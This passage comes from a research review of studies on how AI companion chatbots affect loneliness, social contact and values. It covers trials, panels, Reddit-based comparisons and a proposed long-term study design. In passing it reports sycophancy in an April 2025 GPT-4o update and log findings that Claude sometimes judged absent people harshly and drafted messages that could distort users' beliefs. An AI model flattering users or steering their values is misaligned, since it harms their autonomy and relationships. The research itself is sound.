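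Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or social health. However, with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect an effect only if it was about d = 0.45 or larger, which is over twice the effect on social satisfaction in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game group after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

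Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported a greater impact on their relationships and social interactions (a correlation of 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that seeing a chatbot as humanlike helps cause this impact. But people who saw the word games as more humanlike also reported a greater impact on their social lives (0.33). Word games such as Wordle probably had little effect on friendships, so part of both correlations may come from people who tend to give high ratings to everything. Seeing the chatbot as humanlike also did not predict scores on a separate questionnaire about social health.

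Guingrich and Graziano gave participants a short personality test on the first day but did not repeat it, so their trial cannot show whether three weeks with Replika changed anyone's personality.

Comparing a chatbot with another person is closer to what worries people about companions. Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues did this in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), with 296 students in their first semester of university. Every day for two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal.

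According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students in the trial who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another person.

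This trial comes close to measuring the replacement effect directly, but the result may not apply to every kind of human contact. Two new university students have a lot in common and may hope to become friends, so texting each other may help more than calling a tired relative would. Because the main outcome was loneliness, the trial also does not show whether texting a person makes people more patient or generous than texting a chatbot does.

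### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao and colleagues randomised participants to go without AI for one day or fourteen days. Fourteen days reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than one day did. The fourteen-day group also reported more in-person contact and social support, but showed no detectable change in emotional state or general well-being.

Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This probably excluded the people most attached to a chatbot, who matter most for research on companions. Payment may also have affected who stayed in the trial. In the fourteen-day group, who could earn an $80 bonus, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group, who could earn $5.71.

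This uneven attrition could create a difference between the groups even if abstaining had no effect. Suppose the one-day group lost the same kinds of people as the fourteen-day group, plus an extra 11.6% of its members. Those extra people would make up 13.5% (11.6 ÷ 85.9) of the one-day group's members who would have stayed if they had been in the fourteen-day group. To produce the whole difference of 0.10, their loneliness would have to have fallen about 0.74 standard deviations (0.10 ÷ 0.135) more than that of the people who stayed.

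Such a large gap is unlikely, so attrition probably does not explain the whole effect. But a gap of about 0.08 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to account for attrition, though reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured reasons for dropping out.

Among those who finished, 19% of the fourteen-day group and 8% of the one-day group used AI when they were supposed to abstain. The estimate is therefore close to an intention-to-treat effect, and complete abstention might have a larger effect.

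Two weeks after the trial ended, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. The break may have had a lasting effect, but part of the difference may come from the fourteen-day group continuing to use AI less. They reported using it less than the one-day group after the trial, though ChatGPT's records, which about half of the original participants shared, showed no significant difference. Only 442 of the original 625 people answered the follow-up survey.

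We can't infer how much lonelier AI had made these people from how much their loneliness fell when they stopped using it. Felton (2026) explains why in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*. A trial of joining social media needs people who have never used it, and a trial of quitting needs people who already use it, so the two trials study people with different histories. Felton imagines a user, Alice, who has developed a habit of comparing herself with others on social media. Quitting for three weeks may do little to break the habit, although three weeks of heavy use might be enough for a newcomer to develop it.

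Suppose that a year of talking to a chatbot lowers the woman's patience from 60 to 50 on a 100-point scale. If two weeks without it raise her patience only to 52, an abstention trial will measure an effect of 2 points, although the chatbot lowered her patience by 10. If she misses the chatbot and becomes irritable, her patience might fall to 47, and the chatbot would appear to have made her more patient. Two weeks may also be too short for friends who stopped calling her during the year to start again.

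Stopping chatbot use can also have a larger effect than starting it. A new user might take months to stop asking colleagues for help, whereas someone who relies on a chatbot every day may have to ask several people on the first day without it. This could be why loneliness fell more among participants with older ChatGPT accounts.

An abstention trial is a good guide for someone deciding whether to take a break from a chatbot. To learn how using a chatbot for a year affects people, researchers would need to start with people who do not use one.

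### Measuring traits over months

The best precedent for measuring changes in character over months is a coaching trial that predates ChatGPT. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018) describes the plan for the trial, and the results appeared in 2021. The participants' most common goals were to feel less negative emotion, become more conscientious and become more extraverted. The researchers randomly assigned people to start the coaching or join a waiting list.

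*Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* measured personality before three months of coaching, at the end, and again three months later. The paper calls its results the strongest evidence to date that an intervention can change broad personality traits in people outside clinical treatment.

PEACH shows that researchers can run a trial of this length with more than 1,500 people, and that a chatbot can change how participants describe their personalities. The participants had chosen a goal, and the app gave them exercises designed to achieve it, so the trial does not show that a chatbot can change people who are not trying to change. A companion might change a user's character even if the user isn't trying to change and the companion isn't designed to change them.

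The waiting list also has drawbacks. People who know they will get coaching later may put off trying to change on their own, which would make the coaching look more effective than it is. Once they start the coaching, no uncoached group is left for comparison, so the later follow-up can show whether changes lasted but not how much people would have changed without coaching.

Kirk and colleagues may soon publish evidence that bears more directly on values. Every week, their participants also talked with the chatbot about a moral dilemma and about whether to donate part of a bonus to charity, but the researchers plan to publish those results separately. None of the trials in the table below has reported results from a general values questionnaire such as the PVQ-RR, and only two have reported changes in a character or personality trait.

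| Trial | What the researchers randomised | Length | Main outcomes | Effect estimated | Values or character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot, topic, memory | 4 weeks | Attachment, psychosocial health, beliefs about AI | Disposition, topic | Not reported |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | 3 weeks | Social satisfaction, preferred source of advice, humility | Disposition | Intellectual humility |
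| Akbulut and colleagues | No information about the user, memory or profile | 5 days | Closeness, disclosure, attitudes to advice | Disposition (personalisation) | None |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, type of conversation | 4 weeks | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | Mode and topic | None |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | Loneliness, social health | Access | Personality at the start only |
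| *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | 2 weeks | Loneliness | Access, replacement | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 2 weeks, plus follow-up after 2 more | Loneliness, social contact, well-being | Abstention by existing users | None |
| Stieger and colleagues | Coaching or waiting list | 3 months, plus follow-up after 3 more | Personality traits | Access to a coaching chatbot | Traits that participants wanted to change |

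## Following existing users: panels, matched comparisons and product changes

Few people would let a researcher decide whether they talk to a companion for a year, so studies that long have followed people who made the choice themselves. This brings back the problem of selection. Most of these studies measured loneliness or well-being, but a study of values would face the same difficulties.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

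Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. At least one survey was answered by 2,149 people, and 979 answered all four, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, such as for company or advice on a life decision.

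People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next. People whose use had gone up tended to feel more isolated four months later. This suggests a loop, but the second finding depends on how the researchers measured loneliness. They measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict a significant drop in connection.

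In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that the broader measure is closer to a stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to reshape. Dunn may be right, but a significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on another do not show that the two effects differ, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. If Dunn is right, a panel that finds chatbot users growing lonelier within a year might still have little chance of detecting a change in their values, which are more stable than a feeling of isolation.

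### Stable differences and changes within a person

A common tool for questions that run in both directions is the cross-lagged model. It uses people's answers in one survey to predict their answers in the next:

loneliness in May = a + b·(loneliness in January) + c·(use in January)

use in May = d + e·(use in January) + f·(loneliness in January)

The cross-lagged effects are c and f. If c is above zero, among people who were equally lonely in January, those who used a chatbot more were lonelier in May.

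Suppose that chatbots do not affect loneliness, but that people who are usually lonely use them more. In January, a heavy user and a light user both score 5 out of 10 for loneliness, which is lower than usual for the heavy user and higher than usual for the light user. By May, both have returned to their usual levels, so the heavy user is lonelier than the light user.

| | Usual loneliness | Loneliness in January | Loneliness in May | Minutes of use per day |
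|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user | 7 | 5 | 7 | 60 |
| Light user | 3 | 5 | 3 | 20 |

In the model, for two people with the same loneliness score in January, 40 extra minutes of use a day is associated with 4 extra points of loneliness in May. The whole effect is regression to the mean, because the two people's scores drift back towards different averages.

A newer version, the random-intercept cross-lagged model, estimates each person's usual level and analyses only departures from it. Both people used the chatbot exactly as much as usual in January, so their departures in use are zero and cannot predict anything, and the false effect disappears. Evidence of influence must come from people whose use changes. If the heavy user talks for 80 minutes a day in May instead of the usual 60, then scores 8 in September instead of the usual 7, and many other people show the same pattern, more use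 may be making people lonelier. The model needs at least three surveys, because with only two, researchers cannot separate a person's usual level from a temporary departure.

This method accounts for causes that stay the same throughout the study, such as a shy temperament, but not for causes that change. Suppose a woman's marriage starts to fail in the spring. In May she starts talking to a chatbot more than usual, in the summer her husband moves out, and by September she is more isolated. Her chatbot use rose before her isolation did, as it would if the chatbot had made her more isolated, but the failing marriage explains both changes.

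Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, including breakups and moving house. Breakups tended to precede a fall in social connection, but major events did not predict more chatbot use. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but it does not rule out a gradual cause, such as a failing marriage or slowly developing depression.

Another limitation is that each survey covered the previous four months as a whole. If talking to a chatbot makes someone feel isolated within days, their reported chatbot use and isolation will both rise in the same survey, so the order of the surveys will not show which rose first.

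### The Character.AI panel

Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. They conclude that sustained companionship with chatbots predicts lower well-being because it is associated with less human contact. With only two surveys, they could not separate changes within a person from stable differences between people.

The order of events is also not entirely clear, even though the study ran for a year. How intensively people used the app at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later (standardised coefficient −0.03, p = 0.51). The link was indirect, through how intensively they used chatbots at the second survey, when they also reported their well-being and the time they spent with other people in person. Heavier users spent less time with people, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

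Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the chatbot displaces human contact. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang compares chatbot companionship to a snack, which appeals in the short term but does not nourish. The data would look the same if some people lost touch with their friends during the year, became unhappy and turned to the chatbot more. In either case, the indirect effect through reduced human contact is small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at the start would have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through this route.

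The researchers simulated people's use at points between the two surveys to test whether the timing mattered. The association between simulated use and later well-being was negative at every point, but it weakened as the simulated use came closer to what people reported in the first survey. Because the simulation blends the two real measurements and adds noise, it contains no new information about what happened between the surveys.

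Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey. The researchers could not contact about 60% of the original group because they were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment platform. Losing this many participants can make simple averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the difference may partly reflect who returned. The first figure covers everyone, while the second covers only those who returned, and people with higher well-being were less likely to do so.

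Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to adjust for attrition. One equation estimates each person's chance of returning. Someone who returned despite a low chance probably had a reason that the survey did not record. A second equation predicts well-being and includes a term that is larger for such people. If they are unhappier than their other answers would suggest, the unrecorded reasons for returning seem to be associated with unhappiness, and the method adjusts the results for this.

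To do this reliably, the method needs something that affects whether people return but has no other connection to the outcome. Zhang and colleagues used the number of tasks each person had previously completed successfully on Prolific. An increase of one standard deviation in this number roughly doubled the odds of returning. The correction therefore assumes that survey experience has no other connection to later well-being. This is doubtful, because someone who completes thousands of paid surveys may be short of work or spend a lot of time alone at a computer. The method also assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a bell curve. Researchers can avoid relying on these assumptions by calculating bounds on how far dropout could have shifted the result.

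### Matching Replika users with other people

Reddit keeps years of old posts, so researchers can see what people wrote before they started using an AI companion. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 people who had used phrases such as "my Replika" in the largest Replika forum. They collected each person's Reddit posts and comments from the year before and the year after they first posted in any Replika forum.

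They compared these people with three other groups, who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about films and cute animals. Because the groups may have differed from the start, the researchers used matching, which compares each user with non-users who looked similar beforehand. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often they posted, the words they used and how much distress they had expressed. They then sorted people into groups with similar estimates and compared users with non-users only within those groups.

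Matching left 1,984 Replika users and reduced the largest difference between the groups on any measured characteristic from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations. That meets the usual standard for matching, but it is larger than many of the effects found in chatbot trials.

Yuan and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among matched non-users from the change among Replika users. *Deflecting the Value Compass* used the same subtraction but compared randomly assigned groups.

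The share of posts that software classified as lonely rose more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points depending on the group. The share of posts suggesting suicidal thoughts also rose more, by 0.61 to 1.39 points. Replika users also began to use more interpersonal language, which Yuan and colleagues regard as a good sign.

For these figures to measure Replika's influence, users and matched non-users must have been going to change by the same amount without it. A life event that prompts someone to try Replika breaks this assumption. Suppose that 2% of a man's posts sound lonely in an ordinary month and 14% in a bad one. His partner leaves him, he joins a Replika forum a month later, and he remains unhappy for another six months. Replika has no effect on him. His averages are

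year before: (11 × 2 + 1 × 14)/12 = 3%

year after: (6 × 14 + 6 × 2)/12 = 8%

His match has one bad month every year, and so averages 3% both before and after. Difference-in-differences gives (8 − 3) − (3 − 3) = 5 points, all due to the breakup. Matching on the previous year's average does not help, because that average is the same whether the bad month has just begun or ended long ago.

Monthly figures could show that the man's distress began to rise before he joined. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, which is somewhat reassuring. But if he had joined on the day his partner left, the figures would show no earlier rise.

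The researchers' own interviews with 18 companion users suggest that this kind of confounding is common. Many had started when they were lonely or had nobody else to turn to. One had lost a partner and chose a celebrity chatbot that seemed similar to her.

The starting date is also a problem, because users may have talked to Replika for months before their first post in a Replika forum, and the "before" year would then include those months. The researchers identified users from posts written between January 2023 and February 2025, a period that includes Replika's sudden removal of erotic role play. Some users may have joined a forum because they were upset about the removal, and their later distress would then be a response to losing part of the companion.

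Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial of Replika shows that researchers can randomly assign volunteers to use a companion, at least for short periods, although Yuan and colleagues argue that random assignment would be neither practical nor ethical. The Reddit study makes it likely that people express more distress, relative to similar people, after they join a Replika forum, but it gives little idea of how much of that distress Replika causes.

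### When a company changes the chatbot

A breakup may lead someone to start using a chatbot, but it does not lead the company to withdraw one. If many users become distressed on the day a company changes its product, a coincidence in their private lives is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can look for such a jump with an interrupted time series:

expected distress on day t = a + b·t + θ·D + ψ·D·t

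Here t is the time in days from the product change, and D is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. b is the existing trend, θ is the sudden jump, and ψ is the change in the trend.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 disruptions to AI companions and analysed 19 of them with a more elaborate version of this model. It used about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums, covering the period from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. It used forums about films, mental health and Alexa to account for background trends. After a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. The estimated rise for suicidal thoughts was 12%, but the uncertainty interval included zero.

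These averages probably overstate how people respond to product changes in general. Do and colleagues counted a change as a disruption only if it cut off access to the companion or users reacted badly to it. The people who post in a forum also change from day to day, and a disruption draws in those who are upset. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) has a similar limitation because it compares reviews of different versions of Character.AI without following individual reviewers. A drop in ratings may only mean that different people were writing reviews.

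Even a perfect estimate would measure the effect of losing or altering a companion that people were used to. As with trials of giving up AI, this is not simply the reverse of the effect of having had it. Grief adds to the problem because it can temporarily change how people feel and behave, whatever effect the chatbot had on them before.

The table lists four changes that could serve as natural experiments. None of the studies of them measured users' values beforehand.

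| Change | Users affected | Grief or protest | Possible comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role play, February 2023 | Users worldwide, mainly subscribers | Both | None |
| GPT-4o becomes more sycophantic, April 2025 | People using GPT-4o | Complaints | Users of other models |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026 | People using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Both | Users of other models |
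| Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chat, November 2025 | Users under 18 | Distress among some | Users just over 18 |

Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. In response, the company removed erotic role play for everyone, without warning, and restored it for existing users about seven weeks later. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the change to 63 (0.65%) after it. Negative posts also became more common, which did not happen at the same time in 2022 or after a different Replika update.

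The average number of posts per day rose from 93 to 374, so different people were probably posting. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this comparison cannot establish causation. They therefore ran an experiment in which 320 companion users imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold expected to mourn it far more than those who imagined no change (51 against 8 on a 100-point scale, when they could not reverse the update). The experiment measured how people expected to react, which may differ from how they would react.

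If Replika had removed the feature only in Italy, researchers could have compared Italian users with users elsewhere. A national ban allows this comparison if people do not get round it and nothing else changes in that country at the same time. But researchers would need to have surveyed both groups before the ban, and bans rarely come with enough warning.

An outage would probably cause less grief, because most people expect the service to return. It could show whether people call a friend on an evening when their chatbot is unavailable. But a few hours without a chatbot would reveal little about a change in character that took a year to develop.

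**GPT-4o.** OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, restored it after users objected, and retired it six months later with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. In a sample of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that about 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes. Both samples come largely from people who joined a protest, so they leave out users who missed GPT-4o without posting about it or were glad to see it go.

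The people with AI partners in *Large Language Lovers* also regarded the switch to GPT-5 as a turning point in their relationships. For people who move to another model, the retirement of GPT-4o changes their companion's disposition but doesn't end their access to one. It is also hard to tell exactly who had been using GPT-4o, because Wu notes that by September 2025 ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The conversations that matter most for research on companions were therefore the most likely to involve a different model.

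The April 2025 update may have been more informative about influence. It made GPT-4o excessively agreeable without taking it away from anyone, and users did not choose the change. With surveys from before and after the update, researchers could have tested whether sycophancy changed people's views. But OpenAI reversed the update within days, which left little time for any effect to build up.

**Character.AI** first limited users under 18 to two hours a day, then barred them from open-ended chat. This rule offers the most promising comparison of the four. Users just under 18 lost access while those just over 18 kept it, and the two groups are otherwise likely to be similar. Researchers could compare them using a method called regression discontinuity. The comparison would weaken if teenagers lied about their age or moved to another app, and the younger group would regain access within weeks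 as they turned 18. Reddit posts are of little use here because they seldom reveal the writer's exact age.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed only adult Character.AI users before and after this restriction. A similar panel that included 17-year-olds would have recorded how they were doing before they lost access.

### What conversation logs show

Companies hold records of far more conversations than researchers could collect through surveys. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and MIT analysed more than 3 million conversations for emotional content and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. An average across all users could therefore hide large effects on the people most likely to be affected.

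*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that in both this analysis and the accompanying trial, ChatGPT use was associated with less loneliness, but also with less socialising and more dependence on the chatbot. The trial, by Fang and colleagues, had no group without a chatbot, so participants' loneliness might have fallen anyway.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measuring effects on values. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could distort users' beliefs, lead users to make value judgements that were not really their own, or lead users to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude passed firm moral judgement on people based only on the user's account. In others, it wrote entire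 personal messages that users seem to have sent unchanged. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm.

Conversations like these could make the woman in the opening example less patient with her friends. The analysis identifies a potential for influence, but nobody checked whether the users had changed. If Claude tells her that a friend is selfish, she may believe it, ignore it or already have thought so. The log doesn't record which unless she mentions it.

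Logs can also make users seem to have changed when they haven't. Someone who begins to write about loneliness after three months may have become lonelier, or may now trust the chatbot enough to mention it. If she then stops writing, she may have made new friends, switched to another app or become too depressed to talk. Logs also contain no data on non-users, so they cannot show how users would have changed without a chatbot. They are much better at measuring exposure, because people are unlikely to remember accurately how often they talked to a chatbot or what it told them. Combined with surveys of the same people, logs could show which kinds of conversation precede a change.

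### Comparing these findings with the trials

Short experiments and long-term surveys seem to give conflicting results on loneliness. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which companions eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. Folk and Dunn found that people felt more isolated after they used chatbots more. Dunn argues that both findings can be true, because something that feels good at the time may do harm over months.

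Trials lasting two or three weeks fall between these results. Replika did not detectably reduce loneliness compared with word games, and in another trial a supportive chatbot did no better than a journal. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell when people gave up AI for two weeks. These findings fit the idea that the benefit fades and a small harm follows. But confounding could also explain Folk and Dunn's result, and the trials differ in too many ways to reveal a trend over time.

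The trial by Fang and colleagues and the Character.AI panel both found that heavier users were worse off. Their agreement is weaker evidence of harm from heavy use than it seems, because participants in both studies chose how much to use a chatbot.

The evidence is stronger that chatbots take time away from other people. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users spent less time with others in person, and Zhao and colleagues, who used random assignment, found that people reported more in-person contact after a longer break from AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent socialising, but their trial compared it with another kind of chatbot. Using a chatbot at all may affect how much time people spend socialising more than how agreeable the chatbot is.

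The trials neither confirm nor contradict Yuan and colleagues' finding on suicidal language. Suicidal thoughts are rare enough that a trial with a few hundred people in each group could easily miss a real increase.

Observational methods may work somewhat better for values than they have for loneliness. Loneliness can change a lot in a month, so a score from before someone adopted a chatbot soon becomes a poor guide to how lonely they would have been without it. Values normally change slowly, so an earlier score should stay useful for longer, and matching people on it should remove more of the confounding. This would not hold for people who took up a companion during an upheaval that was also changing their values.

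## What a study of lasting change would need

In the longest randomised chatbot trial described so far, the treatment lasted three months, and the studies that lasted a year followed people who had chosen their own companions. To find out whether a companion has a lasting effect on people's values, researchers would need to combine random assignment with a follow-up of a year or more. The study below illustrates how they could do this.

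### A candidate study

The researchers recruit adults who do not talk to a chatbot about personal matters. Participants can use AI for work, because people who never use it are harder to find.

Before anyone mentions an AI companion, participants fill in the full PVQ-RR twice, a month apart. They also play a dictator game, install an app that records how long they spend on the phone to friends, and name four friends or relatives who agree to answer questions about them.

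A computer then picks half of the participants at random. For a year, the researchers encourage this half to use a companion by giving them a free subscription, help with setting it up and a weekly reminder. The other half get the same number of messages, but about the surveys. Participants in both groups can choose whether to use a companion.

When someone first opens the study's companion, the software randomly sets it either to mostly agree with the user or to question the user's account of events. People decide to log in before they know which version they will get, so the two groups of users should be alike at the start.

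All participants answer surveys 1, 6, 12 and 24 months after the encouragement begins. Researchers can compare the one-month results with those of existing trials and use the six-month results to see whether effects build up or fade. The subscription ends just after the 12-month survey, on a date participants know from the start, so the last survey shows which effects remain about a year later. The friends answer at the start, at 12 months and at 24 months, and the researchers do not tell them who received encouragement.

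| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Everyone encouraged with everyone not encouraged | Intention-to-treat effect of the encouragement |
| The same difference, divided by the difference in use | Access effect among people whom the encouragement moved |
| Agreeable with challenging companion, among everyone who logged in | Disposition effect |
| Any of the above at 24 months | What remains a year after the subscription ended |
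| Heavy with light users | No causal effect, because people chose how much to talk |

The dose and replacement effects would need further random groups, with limits on daily use or a human to talk to.

### Who the encouragement moves

An encouragement design randomises who is encouraged to use a companion instead of randomising use itself. Suppose 60% of the encouraged group use a companion, compared with 20% of the other group. Because the groups were assigned at random, about 20% of people in each would use a companion whether or not they were encouraged, and about 40% would not use one either way. The remaining 40% would use one only if encouraged.

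If the encouragement works only by getting people to use a companion, it cannot change anyone whose use stays the same. The 40% whom it moves must then account for the whole difference between the groups. If the encouraged group ends up valuing benevolence 0.04 standard deviations less, the effect on the people it moved is

−0.04 / (0.60 − 0.20) = −0.10

Chen and colleagues used the same calculation in their hospital experiment, and it depends on the same assumption, that the offer has an effect only through use. The weekly reminders could violate that assumption. If they prompted people to think about their friends and so raised benevolence by 0.01, the visible difference would be −0.03 and the estimate −0.075, since dividing by 0.4 multiplies any such side effect by 2.5 along with the rest of the difference.

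The calculation also assumes that encouragement puts nobody off. Suppose it persuades 45% of people to use a companion, but another 5%, who would have found one on their own, refuse because they dislike being pestered. The difference in use is still 40 points. If a companion lowers benevolence by 0.10 in the people it persuaded and would have lowered it by 0.30 in the people it put off, the estimate is

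[0.45 × (−0.10) − 0.05 × (−0.30)] / 0.40 = −0.075

which is not the effect on either set of people. Researchers cannot check this assumption directly, but they can make it more plausible by letting people turn the reminders off.

Use is also a matter of degree. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid some users to stay off one of the platforms for six weeks and others for one week. They scored each person's compliance from 0, for someone who used the platform as often as the average control participant, to 1, for someone who never used it. Their estimates apply to people who stayed away because of a $150 payment.

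In the candidate study, the access effect applies to people who needed persuading to try a companion. It leaves out the 20% who would have sought one out, who may be lonelier and more easily influenced. The disposition comparison can include them if they use the study's companion rather than a rival product.

### How many people it would take

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

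n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. A reasonable target is d = 0.1, about the size of a roommate's influence on grades. Because the formula squares d, anything that dilutes the effect by half quadruples the number of participants needed.

| Assumption added at each step | People to recruit in each group |
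|---|---|
| Effect of 0.1, everyone follows the assignment and nobody drops out | 1,568 |
| Encouragement changes use for only 40%, so the visible effect is 0.04 | 9,800 |
| 40% drop out before the last survey | 16,300 |
| Researchers adjust for a baseline score that correlates 0.7 with the final one | 8,300 |

The last step helps because a person's earlier score explains much of the variation in the later one. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the earlier score explains 0.7² = 49% of the variation, so the researchers need only 51% as many people as they would without this step.

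That correlation may be too high. It is close to what Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues found over four years, but in the Dutch panel the correlation between consecutive surveys averaged only 0.53, which would raise the number of people needed in each group to about 11,700. Averaging two baseline surveys would lower that to about 10,300, if most of the instability is noise. The dictator game is even noisier. One study found a retest correlation of 0.36 over 124 days, which would raise the number to about 14,200.

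Dropout could also be higher than 40%. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for four weeks, but when Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users again after a year, only 37% responded. At that rate, the study would need to recruit 13,500 people instead of 8,300.

Spending on stronger encouragement would help more than spending on recruitment. If encouragement changed use for 80% of people instead of 40%, the study would need 2,450 participants rather than the 9,800 in the table. But researchers would probably have to pay people to talk to the companion, and someone who logs in for money may never confide in it.

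The disposition comparison needs far fewer people, because everyone in it has used the companion. If 60% of the 8,300 encouraged participants log in and 60% of those answer the last survey, each disposition has about 1,500 people left, enough to detect a difference of 0.07 with the same baseline adjustment. Researchers with a smaller budget could therefore drop the unencouraged group and still learn whether an agreeable companion changes values differently from a challenging one, though not whether both change values in the same direction.

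A trial of about 16,600 people is large but has a precedent. Allcott and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Meta recruited the Facebook users by placing invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million people, about one in 530 of whom ended up in the main sample.

### Bounds for unequal dropout

The free subscription might keep encouraged participants in touch with the researchers, so that more of them answer the last survey. Respondents who were encouraged would then no longer be comparable to those who weren't. Researchers can use the economist David Lee's 2009 method to calculate how much this could distort the results in the worst case.

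Suppose each group has ten people. All ten people in the encouraged group answer, with patience scores of 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9 (an average of 5.5). Only eight people in the other group answer, and their average is 6. The companion seems to have lowered patience by 0.5, but two of the encouraged people presumably answered only because they were encouraged, and nobody knows which two.

If they were the two least patient, removing them raises the encouraged average to 6.25, and the effect becomes +0.25. If they were the two most patient, the average falls to 4.75 and the effect becomes −1.25. Apart from sampling error, the true effect for the eight who would have answered either way lies between these bounds, so the data do not show whether the companion made people more or less patient.

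*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that the method assumes assignment can change people's willingness to answer in only one direction. Here, that means anyone who would answer without encouragement would also answer with it. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) gives an example where this is doubtful, since a canvasser's visit can make a household easier or harder to track. Reminders about a companion could similarly make some people more willing to answer and others less. Even if dropout rates are equal, the comparison may be biased, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

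The bounds can be very wide. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, had to remove 24% of the control group's results for one task and 29% for another. The estimate for the first task was −4.96, with bounds of −7.01 and −3.34, so the effect was negative across the whole range. The estimate for the second task was +0.77, with bounds of −1.58 and +1.90.

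An encouragement design is particularly vulnerable to dropout because the visible effect is so small. Suppose that 61% of the encouraged group and 60% of the other group answer the last survey. If scores follow a bell curve, the bounds lie about 0.04 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which is as large as the effect itself. Adjusting for baseline scores narrows this to about 0.03. Even Allcott and colleagues, whose experiments lasted weeks rather than years, had a gap in response rates of about two percentage points. They had further evidence that dropout caused little bias, and a two-year trial of companions would need such evidence too. The researchers could also set aside money to find a random sample of the people in both groups who stop answering and interview them in person.

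### Can early results stand in for late ones?

Researchers would not need to wait two years if the one-month survey could predict the final one. An early outcome used in place of a later one is called a surrogate. Doctors often use surrogates, such as tumour size in place of survival.

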